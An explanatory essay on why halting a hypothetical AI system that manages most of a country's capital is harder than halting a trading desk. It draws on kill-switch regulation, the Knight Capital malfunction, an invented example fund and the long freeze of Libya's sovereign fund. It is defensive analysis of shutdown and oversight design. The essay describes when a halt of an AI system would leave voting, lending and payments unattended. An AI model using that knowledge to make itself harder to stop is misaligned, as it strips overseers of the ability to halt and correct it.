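# Why halting a manager of most national capital differs from halting a trading desk

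## What are a trading desk and a manager of most national capital?

The ability to halt a system is a basic safeguard in AI safety. Somebody should be able to stop a program if it misbehaves, or if its operators cannot tell whether it is misbehaving. This is fairly simple for a program that only trades in financial markets, because an operator can block its orders and the market carries on without them. For a program that manages a large part of a country's wealth, trading is only a small part of the work. It also votes the shares of the companies it owns, lends those companies money, and pays out income on which households or a government rely. Halting it interrupts all of this at once, unless somebody has arranged otherwise.

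### The trading desk

A trading desk is a team in a bank or investment firm, or often a computer program, that buys and sells securities such as shares and bonds for profit. It sends orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a stated amount, usually at a stated price or better. The stream of these orders is called the desk's order flow. When someone takes the other side of an order, it becomes a trade. Each trade changes the desk's position, which is what it owns or owes as a result of past trades.

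Suppose a desk buys 10,000 shares at 50.00 and an hour later sells 6,000 of them at 50.20. It has made 1,200 on the shares it sold and still holds 4,000, worth about 200,000. If its operator now blocks its orders, the desk stops trading at once, but it still holds the 4,000 shares, and their value will keep changing. A desk can also sell shares it has borrowed, in which case it owes shares and loses money if the price rises. Either way, the halt makes little difference to the companies whose shares the desk was trading, because the desk was not financing them, and no household was waiting for its payments.

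### The owner and its four authorities

A long-term owner also trades, but slowly. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek (2026), invested S$51 billion and sold S$31 billion of holdings in the year to March 2026, ending the year with a portfolio worth S$518 billion. Its purchases and sales together came to about 16% of that portfolio, whereas a busy trading desk can turn over its entire position several times in a day.

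Most of what an owner does happens between trades. An owner's work can be divided into separate powers, called authorities. A manager of national capital has four: trading, voting, lending and disbursement.

Trading authority is the power to buy and sell assets, including foreign currency and financial contracts. It is the only one of the four that a desk needs.

Shareholders elect a company's directors and decide on some of its most important transactions, and those with larger holdings have more say. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, votes at all shareholder meetings of the companies it invests in, but it typically holds only a percent or two of each. An owner with 60% of the votes can normally elect the board alone.

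Lending authority is the power to lend money to companies and to lend out shares. A manager lends money by making loans or buying bonds. Companies must repay these debts at maturity, and they commonly do so by borrowing again, often from the same lender. If the manager stops lending money, they lose a source of finance. The manager can also lend out shares for a fee, typically to traders who want to sell borrowed shares, as in the desk example. If it stops, the owner loses some fees and traders lose a supply of stock.

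Disbursement authority is the power to pay money out of the fund to citizens or to the state budget. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has accumulated oil revenue since 1976, does both. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, put the fund at $91 billion and its 2026 payment to each eligible resident at $1,200. Because the fund helps finance the state budget and cushions it when oil prices fall, an interruption would affect public services as well as household finances.

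A manager needs no separate authority to reinvest dividends, because it reinvests them by buying assets or making loans. Companies also reinvest profits that they do not pay out, and the owner influences those decisions through its votes and the directors it elects.

A total stop suspends all of the manager's authorities at once. A partial stop suspends only some authorities, or some uses of them. For example, the manager might lose the power to buy new companies but continue making monthly payments to citizens. A staged stop adds restrictions in planned steps, the last of which may or may not be a total stop. These distinctions hardly matter for a trading desk, because blocking its orders suspends the only authority it has.

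### The nearest real institutions

No fund owns most of a rich country's capital, and no AI system runs a national fund. Temasek describes its use of AI as "augmenting human decision-making". In Norway, parliament and government set the framework and the level of risk, and Norges Bank Investment Management leaves operational decisions to managers close to the markets. The Treuhandanstalt, the agency that took over East Germany's state companies in 1990, came closer to owning most of a country's capital, but its main task was to sell those companies. Any account of halting an AI manager of national capital therefore has to be based on institutions that only partly resemble it.

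Norway's fund is the obvious comparison for size, but a poor model for control of a national economy. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is more than $2 trillion, making it the world's largest sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). The fund invests only abroad, so that oil money does not overheat the Norwegian economy, and holds shares in about 7,100 companies. Its average stake is 1.5% of all listed companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *About the fund*. It may not hold more than 10% of any listed company outside real estate, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value*.

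So if Norway's fund stopped voting tomorrow, few companies would be left without a functioning majority. A fund invested abroad is, however, exposed to the decisions of foreign governments, as Libya's was when the UN froze its assets in 2011. Norway also has a separate fund that invests at home, but European Pensions' *Government Pension Fund Norway returns 7.4% in H1* put its capital at 440.1 billion kroner in mid-2026, about 2% of the larger fund's.

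Temasek is smaller, at US$401 billion, and much more involved in its home economy. Companies based in Singapore make up 43% of its portfolio, or roughly S$223 billion, and employ more than 400,000 people worldwide. The Edge Singapore lists the bank DBS, the telephone company Singtel and Singapore Airlines among them. Temasek has a team for voting and governance, and takes part in restructurings and in succession planning for companies' directors and managers. It also trades, runs a private lending business with a portfolio of more than S$13 billion, and pays dividends to its shareholder, the Singaporean state. Of the existing funds described here, it is the closest to an owner whose absence would affect the companies at home, although it is far from owning most of them.

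China's state holdings are closer still in scale, but they are not a fund. At the end of 2025, the state's equity (its share of what the companies own minus what they owe) was 115.3 trillion yuan in non-financial companies and 36.9 trillion in financial ones, according to Xinhua's *China reports progress in state-owned asset management* (2026). The total, 152.2 trillion yuan, was about 109% of China's GDP for the year, which was 140.2 trillion according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026).

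Many of these companies also have other shareholders. The non-financial group had assets of 430.7 trillion yuan and liabilities of 281.2 trillion, a figure that Wei, Qi and Peng (2026), in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议审议多部报告*, took from the same government report. That leaves 149.5 trillion of equity, about 77% of which belongs to the state. The state also finances the companies it owns. Wei and colleagues describe 500 billion yuan of special government bonds, issued in instalments to strengthen the capital of large state-owned banks.

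Even so, these figures do not show that the Chinese state owns most of the country's companies. State-controlled firms made about 28% of the profits of larger industrial firms in 2025 (2,056 billion of 7,398 billion yuan), according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Profit of Industrial Enterprises above the Designated Size in 2025*. Profit is an imperfect measure of ownership, and this count excludes banks, where the state is strong. State ownership is also concentrated in activities that the rest of the economy depends on. Companies run by the central government supply about 80% of domestic crude oil, 70% of natural gas and 60% of electricity, and buy more than 15 trillion yuan of goods and services a year, according to CCTV News' *央企资产总额突破95万亿元* (2026).

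The more important difference for halting is that many ministries and regional governments each supervise part of the holdings, so a failure or suspension in one would leave the others working. A single AI manager would lack that accidental protection.

### The Sanders proposal

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, in the U.S. Senate. The bill would create a different kind of concentration by giving one new federal fund half the stock of every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics.

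The companies would pay this as a one-time tax in newly issued shares, so a company with 100 million shares outstanding would issue another 100 million and hand them over. Firms with other lines of business would first have to separate their AI business from the rest. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion, nearly three times the value of Norway's fund, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

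A commission of seven people, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would run this fund. It would exercise all the fund's voting rights, place as many directors on each board as the shares allowed, and publish its votes at least every quarter. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block an ordinary resolution but would need some support from other shareholders to pass one.

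The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, objects that government representatives with a common agenda on every AI company's board could coordinate companies that are supposed to compete. The bill forbids such coordination, but the institute doubts that anybody could enforce the ban. The same concern applies to any owner with large holdings in every firm in an industry, whether a commission or a program casts the votes.

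Each year Congress could draw 5% of the fund's average market value for direct payments and public services. If that value were $7 trillion, the draw would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. That is about 3% of the almost $12 trillion that US workers earned in 2024, according to Prospect. Under the U.S. Senate text, payouts may not require the sale of shares, and the fund may not rescue failing companies.

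Under these rules, dividends would have to supply most of the cash unless the commission chose to sell shares. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends on half of the stock, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion to all their shareholders. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, describes AI companies as "cash-hungry, with uncertain prospects" and asks how the government would earn income from such stakes.

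Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. As of mid-August, BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, listed no action on it since its referral to the Senate's finance committee. Even if the bill passed, the fund would own half of one industry, not most of the country's companies.

### An invented example fund

No real fund fits, so the worked calculations use an invented one. It belongs to an imaginary rich country, and all amounts are in billions of that country's currency. An AI system manages the fund and has all four authorities.

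| Item | Amount (billions) |
|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 a year |
| Wages | 400 a year |
| Value of all the country's companies | 2,500 |
| Earnings of those companies | 150 a year |
| The fund's shares, 60% of each company | 1,500 |
| The fund's assets abroad, with currency risk hedged | 200 |
| The fund's loans to companies | 150, of which 12.5 matures each month |
| Dividends the fund receives | 45 a year |
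| Payments from the fund to citizens | 3.75 a month |

The fund's assets are worth 1,850 billion, nearly twice the country's annual output. Its domestic shares alone equal 150% of GDP, compared with about 109% for all of the Chinese state's company equity. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figure comes from company accounts, while the invented fund's is a market value. Because the fund holds 60% of every company, nobody else has a majority in any part of the corporate economy.

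The manager's share of company earnings is 90 billion a year. It receives half of this as dividends, and the companies keep the other half to reinvest. The manager pays all 45 billion of the dividends to citizens in twelve monthly payments of 3.75 billion, which add up to about 11% of what the country's workers earn in wages. Because none of the dividends are left over, the manager must find the money elsewhere in any month when they arrive late.

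The loans also need regular decisions. All 150 billion falls due within a year, at 12.5 billion a month, so the AI has to approve 12.5 billion of new or renewed loans every month just to keep lending at its present level.

The hedge on the foreign assets protects the example fund against changes in exchange rates. Such changes took 427 billion kroner off the value of Norway's fund in the first half of 2026. The example fund avoids these swings by agreeing with banks in advance on the rate at which it will sell foreign currency. If the home currency rises by a tenth, the foreign assets lose about 20 billion in home terms and the contracts gain roughly as much. If it falls by a tenth, the fund owes the banks about 20 billion in cash, but its matching gain is in foreign shares and bonds that it has not sold.

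## What does stopping a trading desk do, and why is it usually safe?

An operator can cut off a desk's orders within seconds, but disposing of its remaining positions may take minutes or, for some contracts, years. US and EU rules deal mainly with cutting off orders, and newer British rules deal with disposing of positions.

### The steps of a stop

The operator first blocks new orders from reaching the exchange, then cancels any earlier orders that nobody has accepted yet. Next, the operator counts what the desk owns and owes. Finally, the operator reduces the risk, either by closing the position (selling what the desk owns and buying back what it owes) or by hedging it, which means taking a second position that should gain when the first one loses.

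The small desk described earlier holds 4,000 shares. If it also has an order waiting to buy 3,000 more at 49.90, and 500 of those trade before the cancellation arrives, it ends up with 4,500 shares, worth about 225,000. An operator who counted the desk's shares before cancelling the order would miss the last 500.

To sell quickly, the operator might have to accept 10 cents a share less than the market price, which would cost 450 in total. To sell slowly, the operator could first hedge by selling a contract worth about 225,000 that tracks the whole stock market. If the market then fell by 4%, the desk would lose about 9,000 on the shares and gain about 9,000 on the contract. The desk would still lose money if bad news about that one company lowered its share price.

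Selling and hedging require new orders, which the operator has blocked. A workable stop therefore blocks the trading program but lets someone else trade to reduce the risk.

### What EU and US rules require

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, an ability called "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order so that it can pick out the faulty ones. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a clarification from the EU's markets regulator, adds that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order or any chosen group of them. The firm does not need a single button for all its systems.

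The regulation also requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they go out. If the system repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, it must switch off until a designated employee switches it back on. The firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has checked it and a designated person has approved it.

Other provisions cover the orders and positions that remain after the stop. The firm must be able to calculate its exposure in real time and must compare its own records with those of exchanges and brokers. It must also have a way to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and alternative arrangements for managing those orders and positions. It must review and test these arrangements every year.

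Many firms now buy their trading algorithms from outside suppliers. A firm should be able to suspend such an algorithm without the supplier's consent or help, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is not binding, but the same ability would matter for any fund that rented its AI manager from a technology company.

The main US rule is narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. They must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to execute a trade, according to *Responses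 to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

The text of the US rule has no requirements like the EU's on cancelling open orders and managing leftover positions. But it does require adequate supervisory procedures, and in its first case under the rule, the SEC found that a broker had violated the rule partly by having no procedures for responding to a serious malfunction.

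### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

That broker was Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an update of this router.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the function. When orders carrying the signal arrived on 1 August, they switched on the old function on the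 eighth server, which kept trading after it had filled them.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million completed trades, roughly 1,500 a second, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. ESMA now expects firms to guard against such loops by checking the running total of the small orders against the size of the original order.

Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The trades then piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that lagged in heavy trading and did not display the limits.

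Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The technicians would have done less damage if they had stopped the router before looking for the cause.

When the orders stopped, Knight had a long position (shares it owned) of about $3.5 billion in 80 companies and a short position (shares it had sold without owning them) of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The two totaled $6.65 billion, an average of $148 million for each minute of trading. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, and a stop after five minutes would have left positions of about $740 million.

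The stop ended the new errors, but Knight still had to deal with the $6.65 billion of long and short positions. These partly offset each other when the whole market moved. If all the shares had fallen by 1%, Knight would have lost $35 million on its long positions and gained $31.5 million on its short ones. It had much less protection against movements in individual share prices, many of which its own trading had distorted. In 37 of the companies, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. It had probably bought many shares at inflated prices and sold others too cheaply.

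Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined size. It also had what the SEC calls "significant net capital problems", meaning it had trouble keeping the minimum capital a broker must hold. It paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013), and its parent company combined with another firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

This failure was serious, but its effects stayed within the financial markets. Some other traders got worse prices because of it, and some got better ones. The 154 companies still had the same factories, directors and lenders. Stopping at any point in the 45 minutes would have reduced Knight's loss without taking away anything those companies needed.

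### Winding down what is left

Knight's positions were in listed shares, which owners can usually sell within days. Large banks also hold private contracts that last for years, such as agreements to exchange one stream of interest payments for another. To get out of such a contract early, a bank needs the other party's agreement to end it or a third firm willing to take the bank's place.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, deals with this problem in *Trading activity wind-down* (2022). Since 3 March 2025, the PRA has expected major banks whose trading could affect the UK's financial stability to be able to close down all or part of that trading in an orderly way.

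The PRA divides the process into two periods. In the active period, the bank exits every position it can without undue cost, by selling it, ending the contract early, or transferring it to another firm. In the passive period, the bank keeps the rest, which the PRA calls the "rump", and hedges them as far as possible until they expire.

A bank that stops trading may still keep a position because nobody will take it, or because getting out would cost more than keeping it. Suppose a contract has nine years left. Another bank would charge 5 million to take it over, while hedging and administering it would cost 400,000 a year, or 3.6 million in total. Keeping it is cheaper, so the bank would go on managing the contract for nine years after it stopped trading.

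Winding down quickly also costs money, because a bank that must sell a very large position has to offer a discount. A bank that quotes prices to other traders earns the gap between its buying and selling prices, but once it stops quoting, it has to pay that gap to someone else. The PRA expects banks to estimate these costs in advance, along with the cost of the staff, technology and market access they will need during the wind-down. Banks should be able to update the figures within days and the whole plan within weeks.

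All four respondents to the PRA's consultation considered its proposals too prescriptive. The PRA replied that exercises with firms between 2014 and 2021 had shown the need for detail, but it left the choice of exits to the bank because the best choice depends on market conditions. Under its approach, a warning indicator may lead senior managers to meet, but it should not automatically set off a fixed series of actions. An order limit, by contrast, works best when it is automatic. A program can therefore stop new orders, but managing the exit from existing positions needs somebody with judgement who is still in charge.

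The wind-down covers trading and the financing connected with it. The PRA excludes other banking business that the bank expects to continue afterwards, so a bank can close its entire trading business and keep lending to companies as usual.

### The conditions for a safe stop, and the example fund

The Knight case and the British rules suggest that stopping a desk is safe only under certain conditions. The desk should be small relative to its market, so that other traders can replace its orders and it can leave without moving prices much. Knight was too large in the 37 stocks where it accounted for most of the trading. There must also be buyers for the desk's positions, or at least firms willing to take over its contracts.

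No company should depend on the desk's decisions, and normally none does.

The desk's debts should be short-term and easy to add up. Payment and delivery for ordinary share trades fall due within days, and the operator can total the amounts from the desk's records. Long contracts are harder to total because the amount owed can change with market prices. This is one reason the PRA wants banks to forecast their cash needs throughout a wind-down.

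Finally, the firm that runs the desk must survive, with enough money to absorb losses and enough staff to manage whatever remains. Knight barely met this condition.

The table applies these conditions to the invented example fund. Amounts are in billions of its home currency.

| Condition | Typical trading desk | Example fund | Does the fund meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is small beside its market | Does a small part of the trading in most of its shares | Owns 1,500 of the 2,500 of shares in domestic companies | No |
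| Others can buy its positions | Many possible buyers | All other shareholders together own only 1,000 | Not at home; probably yes for the 200 of assets abroad |
| No company depends on its decisions | Companies do not rely on it for votes or loans | Has 60% of the votes in every company, and 12.5 of its loans mature each month | No |
| Its debts are short and countable | Most trades fall due within days | Pays citizens 3.75 a month with no end date, and would owe banks about 20 if the home currency fell by a tenth | Only partly |
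| Its firm survives to manage the remainder | Risk staff and capital remain | The assets remain, but the AI that managed them is suspended | Only if somebody else is ready to take over |

The fund could not sell off its positions as Knight did. To sell a tenth of its domestic shares, it would have to find buyers for 150 billion, as much as all the country's companies earn in a year. If the other shareholders bought them all, their holdings would have to grow by 15%. And if the sale pushed share prices down by 10%, the fund would lose another 135 billion on the 1,350 billion of shares it still held.

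However, the fund has much less need to sell than Knight did. Knight was a broker with limited capital and had to get rid of positions it had never wanted. The example fund bought its domestic shares to keep and did not borrow to pay for them. It can hold them while prices rise and fall, so failing the first two conditions does not by itself make a halt dangerous. That failure mainly prevents the fund from ending the halt by selling everything.

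The other three conditions matter more because they concern work that somebody has to do while the AI is suspended. The fund might miss some good purchases if it stopped trading for a month, but a month without lending, voting or payments would directly affect companies and households.

An operator could therefore use a desk's methods on the fund's trading authority with few changes, by blocking the AI's orders, cancelling those still waiting, counting the positions, and having a person approve any trades needed to reduce risk. These methods do not work for the other three authorities. Blocking a faulty order prevents a trade that nobody needed, but if the operator blocks all loan renewals, the sound ones stop too, and the companies still have to repay their old loans on the agreed dates.

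## What happened when a national fund was frozen for fifteen years?

In March 2011 the UN Security Council froze the assets of Libya's sovereign wealth fund, the Libyan Investment Authority, and most of the fund's foreign assets are still frozen. An asset freeze is a legal order that forbids anyone to use or move assets but does not change who owns them. Nobody planned for this freeze to last fifteen years, and the Council did not appoint anyone else to manage the money.

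### From a total freeze to a partial one

Muammar al-Qadhafi's government set up the fund in 2006 with $40 billion, mainly to invest surplus oil revenue abroad. It had grown to about $56 billion when civil war began in 2011, according to International Crisis Group's *Frozen Billions* (2025). The Security Council feared that Qadhafi would use state money against his opponents, so on 17 March it froze the assets of five institutions, including the fund, the central bank and the National Oil Corporation.

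The order therefore froze the institutions that paid for the Libyan state as well as the one that held its savings. Within months, governments that backed the rebels were asking for money to cover salaries and public services. In August the United States sought the release of $1.5 billion for emergency aid. The Council's sanctions committee needed the consent of all fifteen members, and South Africa hesitated because it did not recognise the rebels' council as Libya's legitimate authority. South Africa agreed after the United States changed the wording so that the money would go to "the relevant authorities", as SAnews' *SA agrees to unfreezing of Libyan assets for humanitarian reasons* (2011) reported.

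On 16 September the Council lifted the freeze on the oil company and partly lifted it on four other institutions, according to the UN Panel of Experts (2024), which advises the Council on the sanctions. Libya's interim government could use the funds those four held inside the country, but their funds abroad stayed frozen. In December the committee released the central bank too. The freeze had lasted six months for the oil company and nine for the central bank.

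The fund and a subsidiary that invests in Africa stayed on the list. The fund had no board of directors at the time, and its head had served under Qadhafi. The oil company and the central bank were working again, so the state had other money for salaries.

The fund has said that $33 billion of its roughly $70 billion is still frozen. The Sentry, an investigative group, calculates that $40–43 billion of $62.85 billion is frozen, but that licences from various governments let the fund manage at least $9.5 billion of the frozen money. By that calculation, the fund can actively manage about half of its assets.

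### What the freeze allowed

The rules allow "routine holding or maintenance" of the frozen assets. Banks may charge reasonable fees for this if their government notifies the sanctions committee first. They may also add interest and dividends to the frozen accounts, but that income is also frozen.

Buying, selling and reinvesting do not count as routine. When a bond matured, the custodian (the institution that holds the assets and carries out instructions about them) collected the repayment and had to leave it as cash. The fund also had to keep its shares in failing companies.

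Banks and governments disagreed about these rules. In 2015 and 2016, the UN Panel of Experts said banks could reinvest the money as long as it stayed frozen, but it later reversed its position. Until a clarification in 2018, the fund treated interest and dividends as "fresh money" that it could spend or reinvest. Britain licensed two banks to renew the fund's deposits, which the panel considers a breach. By late 2024, the panel had found breaches involving 10 countries and 16 financial institutions.

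The 2011 resolution stated that countries "may" permit the addition of income to frozen accounts. That wording may have contributed to the confusion, and some institutions did not pay the income in. In July 2023, others owed the fund $2.188 billion that it had not collected. Some custodians had also stopped sending it regular reports. It was therefore very difficult to count the fund's positions, which is an early step in stopping a trading desk. The panel found that nobody had audited the fund's financial statements since 2008.

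### What it cost

Much of the idle cash was at Euroclear, a Belgian institution that settles securities trades. Its limited banking licence bars it from offering term deposits, which pay interest for a fixed period, and it discourages customers from leaving spare cash in their accounts. Euroclear stopped paying interest on the fund's dollars in November 2015, and the fund still earned nothing on them after interest rates rose in 2022.

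Euroclear charged negative interest, in effect a fee for holding cash, on some other currencies from 2017 to October 2022. The fund puts these charges at $33 million. Euroclear took the money from an account belonging to Bank ABC, the fund's custodian in Bahrain, which then billed the fund. Because the fund had not paid by late 2024, the UN Panel of Experts treats the $33 million as a debt and not yet a loss. HSBC in Luxembourg passed on a further $12.73 million of such charges, which it deducted from a frozen account.

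The fund's missed income is a larger cost, but harder to measure. From March 2011 to the end of 2023, short-term US government debt would have returned about 16%, and a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies about 390%, according to International Crisis Group. The panel counted $5.979 billion of cash in the fund's reinvestment plan. If all of it had been idle from the start, investing it in the government debt would have earned almost $1 billion, and investing it in the index fund about $23 billion. Both figures are too high, because much of the cash arrived later, as bonds matured and companies paid dividends. International Crisis Group, which puts the cash at $20–33 billion, thinks the missed gains could amount to tens of billions.

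The central bank holds some of the fund's money under a separate agreement, $19.7 billion by June 2024, and kept renewing it in term deposits at foreign banks throughout the freeze. The panel regards that as a breach. The deposits earned $3.149 billion in interest, while the dollars at Euroclear earned nothing for years. But the central bank also took more risk by placing $2.353 billion through another Libyan bank, which could not tell the panel exactly where the money was or confirm that it was frozen.

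Fees were a further cost. According to International Crisis Group, one frozen portfolio, which belongs to the Africa subsidiary, paid $178.89 million in management fees between 2011 and 2023 and grew by only $3.29 million (the panel puts the growth at $3.258 million). The London firm that ran the portfolio was trading actively under British licences, so the case is better evidence of poor management than of the cost of inactivity.

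Bank ABC's custody fees are a clearer example. The bank kept charging 0.1% of the portfolio's value, the rate it had set before the freeze, although it no longer provided many of the services the fee covered. It deducted $50.9 million between mid-2019 and the end of 2023. The fund was partly responsible because it never renegotiated the fees.

### Did the lack of active management cause losses?

The fund claimed that its shares had lost 8%, falling from $8.5 billion to $7.8 billion by September 2023, because it could not manage them. The UN Panel of Experts rejected the claim. The fund had paid $8.5 billion for the shares, but they were worth $6.65 billion when the freeze began. From that point, they had gained 17.7% by September 2023 and 35.5% by June 2024. Including $3.176 billion of dividends, the gain by September 2023 was 65.5%. The fund's total frozen assets grew by 11.93%.

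These figures show that the portfolio did not shrink under the freeze, but an active manager might have done better. The gain of 65.5% over twelve and a half years is about 4% a year, far below the return on the S&P 500.

But the fund's own managers might not have matched the index either. Before the freeze, they lost about $1.2 billion on a risky deal with Goldman Sachs. The panel also compared eight accounts that HSBC holds for the fund. The four run by outside managers gained considerably, while two of the four run by the fund lost substantial amounts.

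### What the freeze protected

Many Libyans believe the freeze saved the fund from theft. International Crisis Group spoke to dozens of people in business, politics and civil society who did not want the Council to lift it completely. Libya's ambassador to the UN, who wants reform, conceded that the money "could have been wasted" without it.

The institutions that the UN Security Council released in 2011 faced repeated allegations of corruption. Xinhua's *Libya's Presidential Council refers UN reports on illegal oil exports to prosecutor* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Presidential Council asked prosecutors in August 2026 to investigate UN reports of illegal oil exports. Africa Intelligence's *US Treasury suspends dollar transactions with Libya's central bank* (2026) reports that the Treasury suspended the transactions in November, and that the appointment of the bank's new governor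 had worried the Federal Reserve.

This comparison is imperfect because the oil company and the central bank handle Libya's daily income, which offers more opportunities for theft than savings abroad. The assets that the fund could manage freely are a closer match, and The Sentry found that they had not grown in value since 2011. The fund left a $72 million building in London empty for a decade, losing an estimated $79 million in rent, and its best-known hotel in Johannesburg has been closed since 2020. If the Council had released everything in 2011, the same organisation would have managed the frozen assets too.

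The freeze also protected the fund from some creditors. Belgian courts ordered the Libyan state to pay damages to a trust run by a Belgian prince, and in 2021 Belgium asked the sanctions committee to let the trust collect from the fund's frozen assets. The committee refused, partly because the fund was not a party to the dispute.

In September 2026, the Kuwaiti construction company Al-Kharafi won permission to seize assets of Libya's oil company over a $1 billion debt (Tahir, 2026, *Middle East firm allowed to seize Libya's oil company assets*). A week later, *New setback for Kuwaiti group Al-Kharafi in battle with Libyan sovereign fund* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reported a defeat for the company in its separate case against the fund, though the freeze was not necessarily the reason.

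### What the fund may now reinvest

In 2024 the fund asked the Council for permission to reinvest or rearrange about $8 billion. The UN experts found that its plan counted some cash more than once, and they warned that the money could be misused. They still recommended a limited change, which the Council adopted in Resolution 2769 on 16 January 2025. Fourteen members voted in favour, and Russia abstained for reasons unrelated to the fund.

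The resolution allows the fund to move its cash at Euroclear into low-risk term deposits, as long as the money stays in the same country. Cash with outside investment managers may go into bonds and other fixed-income assets. The principal and all income remain frozen. The Council did not allow active management of the shares, or the transfer of $2.4 billion from Euroclear to Bank ABC, which the experts considered risky.

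The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2819 on 14 April 2026 to deal with practical obstacles. The fund may now move frozen assets to a new custodian in the same country if the committee considers the move unavoidable. This matters because HSBC told the fund in 2023 that it wanted to end their relationship. Governments no longer need to notify the committee each time a bank renews a deposit under an approved arrangement, and some salaries and audit costs may qualify as basic expenses that frozen money can pay for. France and the US pressed for tight safeguards during the negotiations, according to Security Council Report's *Libya* (2026). The Libyan Investment Authority's *LIA statement about UNSC Resolution 2819 (2026)* (2026) presented the result as a sign of the Council's confidence in the fund.

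The UN Security Council's Libya sanctions committee did not issue detailed instructions on requests to invest the frozen money until 6 July 2026, in *Implementation Assistance Notice # 8* (2026). The fund may start a request, but a government must submit it. Belgium's government must do so for the cash at Euroclear, and the government of the country where the asset manager is based must do so for the rest. The request must state the amount, the bank or type of bond, and the length of the investment. Any major change needs fresh approval, and the government concerned must report on the money every year.

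The notice covers reinvestments that the committee permits after the notice's date, which suggests that the committee had approved none in the eighteen months since Resolution 2769. In May the fund was still asking for help reinvesting its "idle cash balances", according to the Libyan Investment Authority's *LIA Statement on the Security Council's Issuance of the Updated Version* (2026). The Council and its committee took a year and a half to put even a simple change, from cash to term deposits, into practice.

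### Why the freeze has not ended

The original reason for the freeze disappeared when Qadhafi's government fell in 2011. In March 2012 the Council promised to release the fund "as soon as practical", but it set no date or conditions for doing so. A new chairman took office that April and advised Libya's leaders to complete a full audit of the assets before asking for their release. Fighting resumed in Libya before anyone had finished the audit.

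Disputed elections in 2014 left Libya with two rival governments, and each appointed its own head of the fund. By the end of 2015 at least four people claimed the job, according to International Crisis Group:

- Hassan Bouhadi, who worked from Malta with the support of the eastern government.
- Abdulmajid Breish, who had the support of powerful groups in Tripoli and refused to step down when the authorities there tried to replace him.
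- Ali Hassan Mahmoud, the choice of a new UN-backed government in Tripoli.
- Mohsen Derregia, chairman from 2012 to 2013, who maintained that his removal was invalid.

Armed groups sometimes decided who could enter the fund's offices. Banks could not be sure that whoever sent an instruction had the right to give it, so the Council had no obvious person to return control to.

A British court recognised Mahmoud as chairman in 2020, which largely ended the contest. Even so, a Libyan court later ordered Derregia's reinstatement, and an appeal court in Tripoli rejected Mahmoud's challenge to that ruling in March 2024. Nobody enforced the reinstatement order, and Mahmoud stayed in office.

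By then many of the Council's members had other conditions, including a single elected government and proof that the fund could manage its money competently. The fund can work on its competence but has no control over whether Libya elects a single government. Some diplomats hoped the prospect of release would encourage Libya's politicians to hold elections, but others admitted that it gave the politicians little incentive, since they could make far more from oil and state budgets.

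The freeze also continues from year to year without a vote, and a single doubtful member of the sanctions committee can block a release.

International Crisis Group and The Sentry disagree about what to do in the meantime. International Crisis Group wants the Council to allow more low-risk reinvestment now and to consider a trial in which the UN or the World Bank manages part of the money jointly with the fund. The Sentry argues that easing the restrictions before the fund reforms would remove its incentive to do so. Both want the Council to set explicit conditions for relief that the fund could realistically meet.

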